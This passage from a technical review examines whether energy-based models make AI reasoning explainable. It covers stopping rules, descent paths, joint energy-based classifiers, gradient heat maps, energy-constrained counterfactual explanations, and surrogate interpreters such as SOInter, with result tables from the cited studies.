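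It is tempting to see this as something that energies do by nature, as though the search could only come to rest on the truth. But the training loss includes a term that rewards exactly this pattern. Let r be the average relative change in the hidden state over the last steps of a training block. The program converts it into a score between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

which is high when the state has nearly settled. It then adds a penalty of −log p if the answer is right and −log(1 − p) if the answer is wrong. For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05.

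| Change per step | Score p | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 |

A run therefore gets a large penalty if it settles on a wrong answer or keeps moving after finding the right one. Chen and colleagues added the term because convergence does not imply correctness. Without the term, the accuracy of a single run fell from 99.0% to 45.3%.

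The movement is still a useful signal, but it comes from training on which answers are right and wrong. The penalty depends on changes in the hidden state, not on the energy, so engineers could also add it to a looped model that has no energy. HRM and TRM get a similar signal from a halting head, a small extra output trained to predict whether the current answer is right. The Energy-Based Reasoner solved 92.4% of puzzles with a halting head in place of the penalty.

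If the state moved continuously downhill without noise, the gradient would eventually stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The energy of a fixed-size state cannot fall for ever, so the gradient would have to shrink towards zero in both cases. Wrong runs keep moving only because the program adds noise, takes large steps and stops after a limited time.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the energy matters for accuracy by replacing the gradient step with an update that the network learned directly, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. Descent is therefore important to this recipe, which they had developed for an energy, but it isn't necessary for high accuracy in general. Looped Flows, a model without an explicit energy, solved 97.9% of the puzzles with one run.

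### Stopping at the right moment

A stopping rule is a practical use of energy as confidence, because stopping means accepting the current answer. Hoover and colleagues compared the stopping rules of six models and counted how often each rule accepted a wrong answer. Each percentage marked "wrong" is a share of the puzzles on which that rule stopped the search.

| Model | Rule | Sudoku: stopped | Sudoku: wrong | Mazes: stopped | Mazes: wrong |
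|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Halting head | 54.5% | 0.62% | 21.4% | 0.16% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Halting head | 85.8% | 2.37% | 99.9% | 3.54% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | Halting head | 87.5% | 1.61% | 66.0% | 1.06% |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | Halting head | 93.8% | 0.05% | 91.2% | 0.73% |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | Small gradient | 99.35% | 0.21% | – | – |
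| CRAM | Energy threshold (Sudoku), no better move (mazes) | 99.996% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

CRAM never accepted a wrong board, while the other rules accepted one on 0.05% to 3.54% of the puzzles they stopped on. The Energy-Based Reasoner's rate was 0.21%, or about 2,600 wrong boards over three test runs. Tiny Recursive Message Passing, which uses no energy function, accepted fewer wrong boards, but its rule also stopped on fewer puzzles.

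CRAM has a perfect record on Sudoku because its trained costs penalise only broken rules. A correct board has an energy of almost exactly zero, and any mistake raises it. The program sets the threshold just above the highest energy of any solved training puzzle. Checking the energy is then the same as checking the rules of Sudoku, which a few lines of ordinary code can also do. The threshold is reliable because the energy happens to match the rules exactly, which a user can confirm by reading the costs. When trained on too few puzzles, CRAM converged to many wrong solutions.

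An energy threshold couldn't have worked on the mazes because an empty board has lower energy than the correct route. Instead, CRAM stops when no single-cell change would lower the energy. Stopping at a local minimum is normally risky, but with dead-end filling, the first local minimum the search reaches is the solution.

The Energy-Based Reasoner's stopping rule did not work on the same mazes, because the model's gradient stayed near 2 even at correct answers, ten times the threshold that works for Sudoku. The published version instead runs for a fixed time on mazes. The choice of threshold also matters on Sudoku, where raising it from 0.2 to 5 reduced the accuracy of single runs from 99.4% to 74.2%.

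The length of the path could also be informative, if harder puzzles took longer. On their project page, Chen and colleagues write that easy puzzles finish in a few steps while hard ones take longer. Hoover and colleagues checked this on 10,000 puzzles sorted by difficulty and found little sign of it in the Energy-Based Reasoner, whose median computation stayed between 3.3 and 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations from the easiest group to the hardest, close to the minimum it can use. CRAM's median increased 22-fold. A long CRAM search therefore suggests a hard puzzle, but the length of a typical Energy-Based Reasoner search reveals little about difficulty.

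### Energies of single cells in a maze

The energy of an Energy-Based Reasoner is a sum with one term for each cell of the puzzle, so people can inspect each term separately. Chen and colleagues did this for mazes and found a fault in an early version. Cells on the route contributed negative energy, so the total fell as the route got longer. For example, if each cell on the route contributes −1, a direct route of 20 cells has an energy of −20 and a detour of 30 cells has −30. Minimising the energy then favours the detour, although the task is to find the shortest route.

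They fixed this by passing each term through the softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive. After retraining, cells on the route contributed more energy than other open cells, so every extra step raised the total energy. Sudoku didn't need the change because every solution fills the same number of squares.

Reading the energies succeeded here, because the designers could see from the terms why the model gave lower energy to certain wrong answers, which led to a repair. But they learned this by comparing terms across possible answers, and someone looking at a single maze could easily misread the same numbers. In the Energy-Based Transformer examples, high energy at a token is supposed to indicate uncertainty about that token. The cells on the maze route have high energy because the model adds energy for each step, but a user who read them in the same way would think the route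 was the least certain part of the answer. Each term also depends on the whole maze, because attention mixes information from all the cells before the network computes the term, so a high value at one cell may be due to something on the other side of the maze.

### The path as an explanation

Apart from the noise, each step in an energy-based model moves the state in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. The energy is a known score, so anyone can check whether it fell. In a looped model without an energy, the only general explanation for a step is that the layers computed it. The energy-based model's path is therefore somewhat easier to explain, provided that people can tell what the states along it mean.

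An observer mostly can't interpret the Energy-Based Reasoner's descent path. A Sudoku state has 20,736 numbers, 256 for each of the 81 squares. The decoder can turn any state into a draft board, so an observer could watch the digits change. However, the decoder computes the scores of the nine digits in a square as weighted sums of that square's 256 numbers, so the square's state can change in at least 247 independent directions without affecting the scores. Such changes can still affect the energy and all the later steps, so two runs might show the same draft board and then diverge for reasons that don't appear on it.

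Pictures of the energy landscape leave out even more. Chen and colleagues show the energy for one Sudoku as a surface with hills and valleys, plotted over the plane through three states of a descent. The other 20,734 dimensions are missing, so a point that looks like the bottom of a valley may not be one. For example, the energy a² + b² − c² forms a bowl when plotted against a and b with c fixed at 0, but the bottom of the bowl isn't a minimum because the energy falls in both directions along c. The plot is accurate at the points it includes, but it can't show whether the search could have lowered the energy by leaving the plane.

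Even if people could read the whole path, it might not show whether the answer is right. In *Are your reasoning models reasoning or guessing?* (2026), Ren and Liu found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model sometimes got stuck at spurious fixed points, which were wrong answers. Having an energy does not prevent this. Chen and colleagues note that their model can settle at spurious minima, and the program then stops as it would after finding the right answer.

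Each run of the Energy-Based Reasoner starts from different random numbers and adds different noise, yet 99.4% of runs end at the puzzle's only solution. Most of these runs would presumably have reached the same answer through other intermediate states, so those states aren't reasons in the way that the lines of a proof are. A proof fails if someone deletes a line it depends on, but a good search is designed to recover from such disturbances. The successful runs all share the same energy function, so a description of that function would explain the answer better than a record of any one run.

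The other models leave paths that are easier to read. An Energy-Based Transformer's intermediate states are probability distributions over words, so a user can watch "fox" become more likely. But each descent covers one token, took only two or three steps in training, and doesn't show how the model connects one sentence with the next. CRAM changes one cell at a time, and people can look up the cost of each change. On a maze, it made at most 290 moves, each removing a dead-end cell, so the path is a complete and readable explanation of the answer. On Sudoku, each move is just as readable, but the moves are random and the program's temperature schedule takes 524,288 of them before it restarts, so a user would learn little from reading them.

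### Comparison with written reasoning

Large language models can leave another kind of trace, a chain of thought, by writing out intermediate steps in words before they answer. A reader can spot a mistake in one of the steps and ask the model to try again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states provide no comparable record.

However, a chain of thought may not describe the process that produced the answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it can be plausible without being faithful. Malloy and colleagues point out that AI systems can generate sophisticated explanations of their own behaviour that have no reliable connection to the processes behind it. They cite work including *Chain-of-thought is not explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) and *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025).

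A descent path is faithful in a narrow sense, because it records the states the program computed. The activations of any neural network are faithful in the same sense, but people don't usually regard a list of them as an explanation. To make the path useful, someone has to interpret it, for instance by decoding the states into draft boards and concluding that 7 was the leading candidate for the corner until a later step replaced it. That interpretation can be wrong in the same way as a chain of thought, because the draft board may show a 7 while the parts of the state that the decoder ignores already favour a 4.

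Researchers can test a chain of thought by changing a step in the text and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. They could test a descent path in the same way, by changing the hidden state halfway through so that the draft board shows a different digit, then continuing the descent and seeing which later digits follow. If the rest of the board changed as the rules of Sudoku require, the draft digit would have influenced the search as the interpretation claims. If the search returned to its earlier course, the draft digit would have been a by-product.

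## Classifiers treated as energy-based models: gradients and counterfactuals

Many of the explanations people use are about the input, such as which pixels mattered or what a loan applicant would have to change. An energy over inputs is more useful for these than an energy over answers. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that every ordinary classifier already defines an energy over inputs.

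### From class scores to an energy over inputs

For each class y, a neural classifier computes a number f_y(x), here called a class score (the usual name is "logit"). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

This is the Gibbs formula with E(x, y) = −f_y(x). Grathwohl and colleagues use the same energy to define a joint distribution over inputs and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, where a single Z covers all inputs and all labels. Summing over the labels leaves a distribution over inputs alone, whose energy is

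E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax, so the classifier's predictions stay as they were.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives one photograph the scores (2, 0) and another the scores (12, 10). The first class has a probability of 0.88 for both photographs, because the scores differ by 2 each time. But the input energies are about −2.1 and −12.1, which makes the second photograph e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, times more probable as an input. Ordinary training uses only the class probabilities, so it does not directly constrain an amount added equally to all of an input's scores. Every classifier therefore has an input energy, but that energy is not guaranteed to be meaningful.

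Grathwohl and colleagues train the network so that it does. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Its training objective has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first is the usual objective for a classifier. For the second, the program lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images it has produced by 20 steps of noisy descent on E(x). It starts 5% of these descents from random noise and the rest from stored images that earlier descents produced. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained for p(x | y) instead of splitting the objective this way, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

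Each descent step takes about as much computation as a whole training update for an ordinary classifier. Training also diverged regularly, and the researchers had to restart it with different settings.

### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.9. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary network was 74.2% accurate and badly overconfident. A JEM with the same architecture was 72.2% accurate and almost perfectly calibrated. There was less to gain on CIFAR-10, where both networks were well calibrated. Users get the benefit through the class probabilities, which any classifier provides, without having to look at the energy.

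The input energy is also useful for flagging inputs unlike the training data. Grathwohl and colleagues tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figures below give the chance that a familiar image scores as more familiar than an unfamiliar one on the given measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | House numbers | Blended photos | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Random noise | One flat colour |
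|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| JEM, input energy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| JEM, size of the energy gradient | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Glow (a generative model), probability density | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

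The JEM's energy was much better at detecting unfamiliar images than the density from Glow, which was nearly always higher for pictures of house numbers than for photographs of the kind Glow had trained on. The energy was an advance among generative models in 2019, but the highest class probability of an ordinary classifier, which takes no extra training, did better on four of the six sets.

The size of the energy gradient did better than the energy itself. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that an image can have a very high density and still be unlike anything the model would produce, if the region of high density around it is tiny. The density must then change steeply nearby, so a large gradient is a sign of such an image.

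Low energy also reflected rather superficial properties. Among the images the JEM generated, the 100 with the lowest energy were all cars. Within each class, the lowest-energy images had a centred object on a white background, while those with colourful backgrounds, such as a forest, had higher energy. An ordinary photograph of a deer among trees might therefore have higher energy than a strange picture of a car.

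For classifiers without this training, the input energy can be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, added random noise to CIFAR-100 photographs and measured how the class scores of an ordinary network changed. Read as densities, the scores were higher for noisy photographs than for clean ones, so anyone who took low energy as a sign of a familiar input would have trusted the network more on the noisy photographs.

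### Heat maps and the shift argument

A popular way to explain an image classifier is a heat map that shows how strongly the score of the chosen class responds to each pixel. The map displays the size of the gradient of f_y with respect to x at each pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the freedom in the class scores undermines this method.

1. Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to every class score.
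2. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so every prediction and every class probability stays the same.
3. The gradient of every class score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.
4. So two classifiers that agree on every possible input can have completely different heat maps.

For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs gives "car" a score of 2x₁ and "truck" a score of 0. The gradient of the car score is (2, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ matters. If we add 5x₂ to both scores, the gradient of the car score becomes (2, 5) and the heat map highlights x₂, even though changing x₂ cannot affect the choice between car and truck.

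The input energy makes it clear what the heat map is mixing. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives f_y(x) = log p(y | x) − E(x), and therefore

∇f_y(x) = ∇log p(y | x) − ∇E(x)

The first term describes which changes would make the model more likely to classify the picture as a car rather than something else, and the second describes which changes would make the picture more probable under the model, whatever it shows. Ordinary classifier training doesn't constrain the second term, but joint training fits it to the data, so the gradient of a JEM's class score is more meaningful than that of an ordinary network. It still doesn't explain the decision, because an edge that is typical of photographs in general can be highlighted as strongly as a wheel.

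A simple remedy is to use the gradient of log p(y | x), or of the difference between two class scores. Adding g changes neither gradient, and neither requires an energy. In the example, the gradient of the car score minus the truck score is (2, 0) in both versions.

Srinivas and Fleuret warn that even this gradient can mislead. Adding a rapid ripple such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a network's loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so small disturbances can dominate it. This objection is weaker than the shift argument because the ripple slightly alters the predictions, and a smooth network couldn't contain such a ripple.

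### Why the gradients of real networks look sensible

Heat maps can be arbitrary, yet those of real networks often pick out the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because ordinary training incidentally brings the density implied by the class scores closer to the real distribution of images. If so, the heat maps should get better or worse as that match does.

The experiment compared four versions of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. The first had ordinary training. The second added score matching, which fits the slope of the energy to the data. The third added the reverse of score matching to spoil the fit, and the fourth added only a penalty on large gradients. A test of each network's implied density started from random images and changed them to raise a class score, then checked whether an independent classifier recognised the results.

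| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| With a gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but the ranking shows that the training had the intended effect.

Srinivas and Fleuret then tested each network's heat maps by replacing the pixels rated least important with the image's average pixel value and measuring how much accuracy remained. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty did best and the one with reversed score matching did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. Since the better networks might just cope better with damaged images, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the ordinary network alone, using all four sets of heat maps. The heat maps from the networks with score matching or a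 gradient penalty again did best, identifying the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own heat maps did, and those from the network with reversed score matching again did worst.

This second result supports the hypothesis but casts doubt on whether the heat maps are faithful, because a gradient from one network can't be a record of how a different network reached its answer. More likely, the better heat maps highlight the object in the photograph, and deleting the background has little effect on any competent classifier.

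The experiment also doesn't establish whether the density is responsible for the improvements. A gradient penalty is one of the two main terms in score matching, and by itself it produced more recognisable images with a smaller loss of accuracy. Smoother gradients might explain both improvements. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they can't explain why the penalty works so well. They advise practitioners to avoid heat maps of class scores or, if that's impossible, to use them only with networks trained in one of these two ways.

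Adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from images altered slightly to fool them, have similar gradients. Several studies that Srinivas and Fleuret cite found that these classifiers' heat maps match what people see better than those of ordinary classifiers. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that training the implied density by score matching may have similar effects to adversarial training, but they did not test this. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adversarial and joint training both use gradients to construct an input that strongly activates the network, then adjust the weights to weaken that response.

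Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed an image until a network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. With an ordinary network the result was unstructured noise, with an adversarially trained one it had some structure but was still unrealistic, and with the JEM, features of a car became visible. The evidence is only a handful of pictures, but it suggests that gradients can be realistic to different degrees, and that a network's gradients can become somewhat realistic without any training as an energy-based model.

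### Counterfactuals that follow the energy

A counterfactual explanation requires a whole path of changes to the input, so it depends even more on what the gradients mean. The standard method searches for an input x′ that the model assigns to the wanted class y⁺ and that stays close to the original x:

minimise loss(x′, y⁺) + λ₁ · distance(x′, x)

Many different inputs can make a classifier predict a chosen class. Altmeyer and colleagues used three existing methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7, and the classifier gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and another looked like an image made to fool the network. The third looked like a 7, but the method that produced it relied on a surrogate model that had learned what digits look like. We can't tell from the classifier's output which of the three best explains the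 classifier.

Their own method, ECCCo (short for energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals), adds two terms:

minimise loss(x′, y⁺) + λ₁ · distance(x′, x) + λ₂ · E(x′, y⁺) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The energy E(x′, y⁺) is again −f_y⁺(x′), the negative score of the target class. It pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the model itself associates with that class. Ω comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to list the classes that remain plausible at a chosen error rate. The term penalises long lists, which indicate uncertainty. The search uses gradient descent, starting at x.

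To judge the results, Altmeyer and colleagues define two averages.

- Unfaithfulness is the average distance from x′ to inputs that the model generates for y⁺ when a program runs 500 steps of noisy descent on its energy.
- Implausibility is the average distance from x′ to real examples of y⁺.

Neither measure is ideal. If the real examples form a ring with a radius of 1, the empty centre is on average 1 away from them, but a point on the ring is on average 1.27 away, so the centre would count as more plausible than a real example. The measure of unfaithfulness rewards nearly the same thing that ECCCo optimises for, because a method that lowers the energy should end up near samples drawn from that energy.

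The shift argument also applies here. In the example with cars and trucks, adding 5x₂ to both scores changes no prediction, but the energy term then pushes the search towards higher x₂, and the model's own samples move in the same direction. For an ordinary classifier, "what the model has learned about the data", as Altmeyer and colleagues call it, therefore depends partly on numbers that play no role in its decisions. The network does compute these numbers, so the counterfactual is faithful to its scores, but not necessarily to what makes it choose one class over another.

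### How much depends on the model

Altmeyer and colleagues compared ordinary networks with JEMs on several datasets. The table shows the results for California Housing, a dataset of house prices. In both columns the model is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. Lower figures are better.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | JEM: unfaithfulness | JEM: implausibility |
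|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness only | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without the conformal term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without the energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo+ (searches fewer dimensions) | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE (uses a surrogate) | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |

ECCCo made the JEM's counterfactuals more plausible and the ordinary ensemble's much less plausible. On a set of credit records, the implausibility of an ordinary ensemble's counterfactuals also rose, from 0.95 to 2.13. Altmeyer and colleagues regard this loss of plausibility as the right outcome for a model that has learned little about its data.

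The last row best supports their view. REVISE produced about equally plausible counterfactuals for both models (0.58 and 0.59), so a user who saw only those could not tell that one model had learned the data much less well. For the JEM, however, REVISE's counterfactuals were as faithful as ECCCo's and more plausible. ECCCo's advantage on this dataset therefore lies more in exposing a poor model than in explaining a good one.

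Nearly all of the effect comes from the energy term. Removing it gives the same results as the closeness method, while removing the conformal term changes almost nothing here. Altmeyer and colleagues, however, found that the full objective usually gave the most faithful results.

On handwritten digits, ECCCo's counterfactuals were only slightly more faithful than those of the closeness method, and they were less plausible. Unfaithfulness fell from 0.247 to 0.243 on a simple network and from 0.249 to 0.248 on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, while implausibility rose from 0.344 to 0.420 and from 0.335 to 0.387, respectively. Neither network had joint training. The figures measure differences in the structure of images, so they aren't comparable with those for house prices.

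The method also has practical drawbacks. The search sometimes follows the energy past the real data. Faithful and plausible counterfactuals also tend to be further from the original input, so a loan applicant would have to change more to be approved.

### A direct test of joint training

The comparison above suggests that joint training makes a classifier's faithful counterfactuals more plausible. Pezzali's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?* (2024), tested this directly. Two of ECCCo's developers supervised the thesis. For each of eight combinations of dataset and network architecture, Pezzali trained one model in the ordinary way and one as a JEM. He then generated counterfactuals for both models from the same starting inputs, using a version of ECCCo without the conformal term.

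In a second experiment, Pezzali trained ten JEMs for each pair from different random starting weights to test whether better generators had more plausible counterfactuals, which a positive correlation would support. The table covers only valid counterfactuals, those that reached the wanted class.

| Dataset and network | Implausibility, ordinary | Implausibility, JEM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, JEM | Correlation among ten JEMs |
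|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0.33 | 1.91 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 0.01 |
| Separable clusters | 2.37 | 2.13 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.21 |
| Overlapping clusters | 0.85 | 0.91 | 92.0% | 91.6% | 0.15 |
| Digits, simple network | 16.50 | 19.17 | 81.4% | 21.8% | −0.25 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 17.07 | 17.53 | 67.3% | 89.3% | 0.51 |
| California Housing | 1.62 | 1.43 | 83.7% | 88.1% | −0.25 |
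| German Credit, larger network | 4.74 | 4.75 | 78.6% | 93.6% | −0.63 |
| German Credit, smaller network | 4.90 | 4.72 | 68.4% | 80.3% | 0.01 |

By Pezzali's criterion of one standard deviation, joint training helped in two cases (the separable clusters and the smaller network on German Credit), did harm in two (the circles and the simple network on digits), and made no clear difference in the other four. He found no pattern in how the cases divided. None of the correlations passes the usual 5% test, which requires a size above 0.632 with only ten models. The largest, for German Credit, is in the opposite direction to the one expected.

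In the circles data, one class forms a central blob and the other a ring around it. With the JEM, counterfactuals aimed at the ring went far beyond it, and many reached the edge of the permitted range. Pezzali describes them as extremely implausible but very faithful. Presumably the energy kept falling outside the ring because training had never raised it there, which would make this another spurious low-energy region far from the data.

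The negative result is weak evidence, and Pezzali gives most of the reasons himself. He used the same search penalties for every dataset, although digits need larger changes than points in a plane, and allowed at most 100 steps. He took no special measures against the instability of joint training. One JEM for digits got only 21.8% right, where guessing would score 10%, so its counterfactuals are of little use for judging joint training when it works. Some ordinary networks were also poorly trained. Very few searches on digits succeeded. For the simple ordinary network, 120 of 4,140 counterfactuals were valid. The missing conformal term is probably a minor limitation, since it made little difference on California Housing.

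His measure of generative quality is also a problem. He subtracts the average energy of the model's samples from the average energy of real data, and counts a lower result as better. But a perfect model's samples would be distributed like the data, so the two averages would be equal and the result would be zero. A strongly negative result means the samples have much higher energy than real data, which suggests the sampler is failing. Grathwohl and colleagues report that training is stable only while the energies of samples and real data stay in the same range. With this measure, the correlations might be close to zero even if better generators did have better counterfactuals.

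### Using counterfactuals in training

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) have since run a more careful experiment in *Counterfactual Training*. They train the network on the counterfactuals themselves, rather than relying on an energy over inputs to produce plausible ones.

1. The program picks some training inputs and, for each, a class other than the one the network currently predicts.
2. It searches for a counterfactual in that class, usually with ECCCo.
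3. It lowers the energy of a real example of the class and raises the energy of the counterfactual. The term to minimise is E(x⁺, y⁺) − E(x′, y⁺), where x⁺ is the real example.
4. It also takes a step from early in the search, before any feature has changed much, and trains the network to keep giving that input its original label. This is a form of adversarial training.

The third step uses the same contrast as joint training, but replaces the samples that start from noise with counterfactuals. If the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the energies of the two balance. The search for a counterfactual can stop as soon as the network is confident enough of the new class, so it may take fewer steps than sampling.

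The table compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones of the same design. The first column uses average distance to real examples. The second compares counterfactuals and real examples as groups, using a statistic whose true value is zero only if the two distributions match, so it avoids the problem with the ring. The third gives the distance to a counterfactual when certain features, such as age, may not change. "Unclear" marks differences not statistically significant at the 1% level.

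| Dataset | Fall in implausibility, average distance | Fall in implausibility, whole distribution | Fall in cost with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable clusters | 26% | 51% | 16% |
| Circles | 59% | 94% | 43% |
| Moons | 20% | 8% (unclear) | 5% |
| Overlapping clusters | −2% (unclear) | −28% (unclear) | 41% |
| Adult (census records) | 0% (unclear) | 34% | 4% (unclear) |
| California Housing | 11% | 63% | 44% |
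| Credit card defaults | 10% | 50% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 66% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70% (unclear) | −35% |

Plausibility improved significantly by at least one measure on eight of the nine datasets. This is much stronger evidence than Pezzali's that training can shape the input energy so that faithful counterfactuals look realistic. The largest gain, 94%, is on an artificial dataset, and the gains on real data are at most about 10% when measured by average distance.

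The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the energy, because the new networks also had adversarial training. Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier work which found that plausible counterfactuals are almost trivial to generate for ensembles trained this way. They also didn't use a JEM as the baseline, and they write that they do not aim to beat JEMs at generating data, so it remains unknown whether counterfactuals make better contrasting examples than samples do.

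A plausible counterfactual may still not be useful. Pezzali gives the example of a company whose past decisions favoured men. If a model were trained on those decisions, the counterfactual for a rejected woman might be that she would have got the job if she were male. This explanation would be faithful and plausible, and it would expose the bias, but she couldn't act on it.

Counterfactual training addresses the second problem by protecting features that people can't change. When the program compares a counterfactual with a real example, it gives both the same value for such a feature, so the network has to make its counterfactuals plausible through the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and under fairly strict assumptions about the data, this makes the model less sensitive to the protected feature relative to the others. They expected counterfactuals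 that leave this feature unchanged to require smaller changes as a result.

For real networks, the two effects don't always occur together. Altmeyer and colleagues measured sensitivity with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. On credit card defaults, sensitivity to the protected features fell from 0.20 to nearly zero, but the counterfactuals required changes that were 18% larger. On Give Me Some Credit, sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71, while the required changes became 66% smaller. On each dataset, judging the training by gradients would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by how much applicants have to change.

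## Energy-based models trained to explain another model

ECCCo takes its energy from the model it explains. If that model is closed, researchers can train a separate energy-based model to imitate it, by giving low energy to input-output pairs collected from the closed model. The energy-based model is a surrogate, so Rudin's objection applies, and the explanation may be wrong where the imitation is inaccurate.

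Two methods of this kind come from overlapping groups at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee introduced SOInter in a 2022 preprint, then revised it and added experiments in a 2024 conference paper, also called *SOInter*. SOInter explains models with many linked outputs, such as a program that gives an article several tags at once. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) explains text written by language models. Both methods also train a second network, the interpreter, to pick out the parts of the input that matter.

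### Why linked outputs might matter

One of SOInter's test problems has two yes-or-no outputs, y₁ and y₂, whose values minimise

E = (x₁y₁ + x₄)(1 − y₂) + (x₂(1 − y₁) + x₃)y₂

The inputs x₃ and x₄ are never multiplied by y₁, but they can still change its value. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, raising x₄ from 0 to 2 changes the lowest-energy answer from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the effect on y₁ comes entirely through y₂.

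Seyyedsalehi and colleagues argue that existing methods handle such cases badly because they look at one output and ignore the rest. One of these methods is LIME, which alters a single input many times, queries the model each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. In the preprint, Seyyedsalehi and colleagues support the argument with an inequality:

H(α | x, y_t) > H(α | x, y_t, y_rest)

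Here y_t is the output to be explained, α stands for the interpreter's parameters, and the entropy H measures uncertainty about them. Seeing the other outputs as well reduces this uncertainty.

The inequality shows that the other outputs carry information, but it doesn't show that a method fails without them. LIME would detect that y₁ switches when x₄ changes, even though it never uses y₂, because the model's prediction already reflects the link. Training an interpreter on all the outputs might still help it learn from fewer examples, but only experiments can show whether it does.

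### How SOInter trains its two networks

An interpreter is good if the model produces the same target output from the selected features alone. A program can't train the interpreter on this criterion directly, because it can't compute gradients through a closed model, so it uses the gradient of the energy instead. After training the energy on the model's outputs for sampled inputs, the program repeats four steps.

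1. The interpreter selects k features of the input x and sets the others to zero, which gives x̃. The program compares two energies for x̃, one with the model's actual answer ỹ and one with the target output changed back to its original value y_t. It adjusts the interpreter to reduce max(0, E(x̃, [y_t, ỹ_rest]) − E(x̃, ỹ)).
2. It queries the model with the new selection.
3. It searches for the wrong answer with the lowest energy.
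4. It adjusts the energy so that the model's answer is lower than this wrong answer by a margin.

Suppose a classifier tags an article "games" and "education", but drops the "games" tag when given only the selected words. If the energy of the selected words is 1 with "education" alone and 3 with both tags, the interpreter's penalty for "games" is 2. If the classifier had kept the "games" tag, the penalty would be zero.

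The last three steps partly address the objection to surrogates, because they keep correcting the energy on the partly blanked inputs that the interpreter produces. When the energy is wrongly lower for the altered answer, the max in the first step also stops the interpreter from learning.

### What SOInter's tests measured

Seyyedsalehi and colleagues compared SOInter with LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X on the artificial problems. Kernel SHAP estimates a feature's average contribution across many combinations of features, and L2X trains a selector together with its own predictor. They added up to 16 irrelevant inputs and checked whether each method picked exactly x₁ to x₄. SOInter did best overall. But requiring all four features is partly wrong for the problem above. If x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, y₁ is 1 whatever x₃ and x₄ are, and if the signs are reversed, y₁ is always 0. So on about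 half the inputs, a correct explanation of y₁ needs only x₁ and x₂.

The tests on real text are better because they rerun the model. Each method selected 30 words per document. The researchers then set all the other words to zero and compared the new tags with the original ones. The table gives the agreement as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Tags | LIME | L2X | SOInter, target output only | SOInter |
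|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bibtex (publication records) | 159 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Enron (emails) | 53 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
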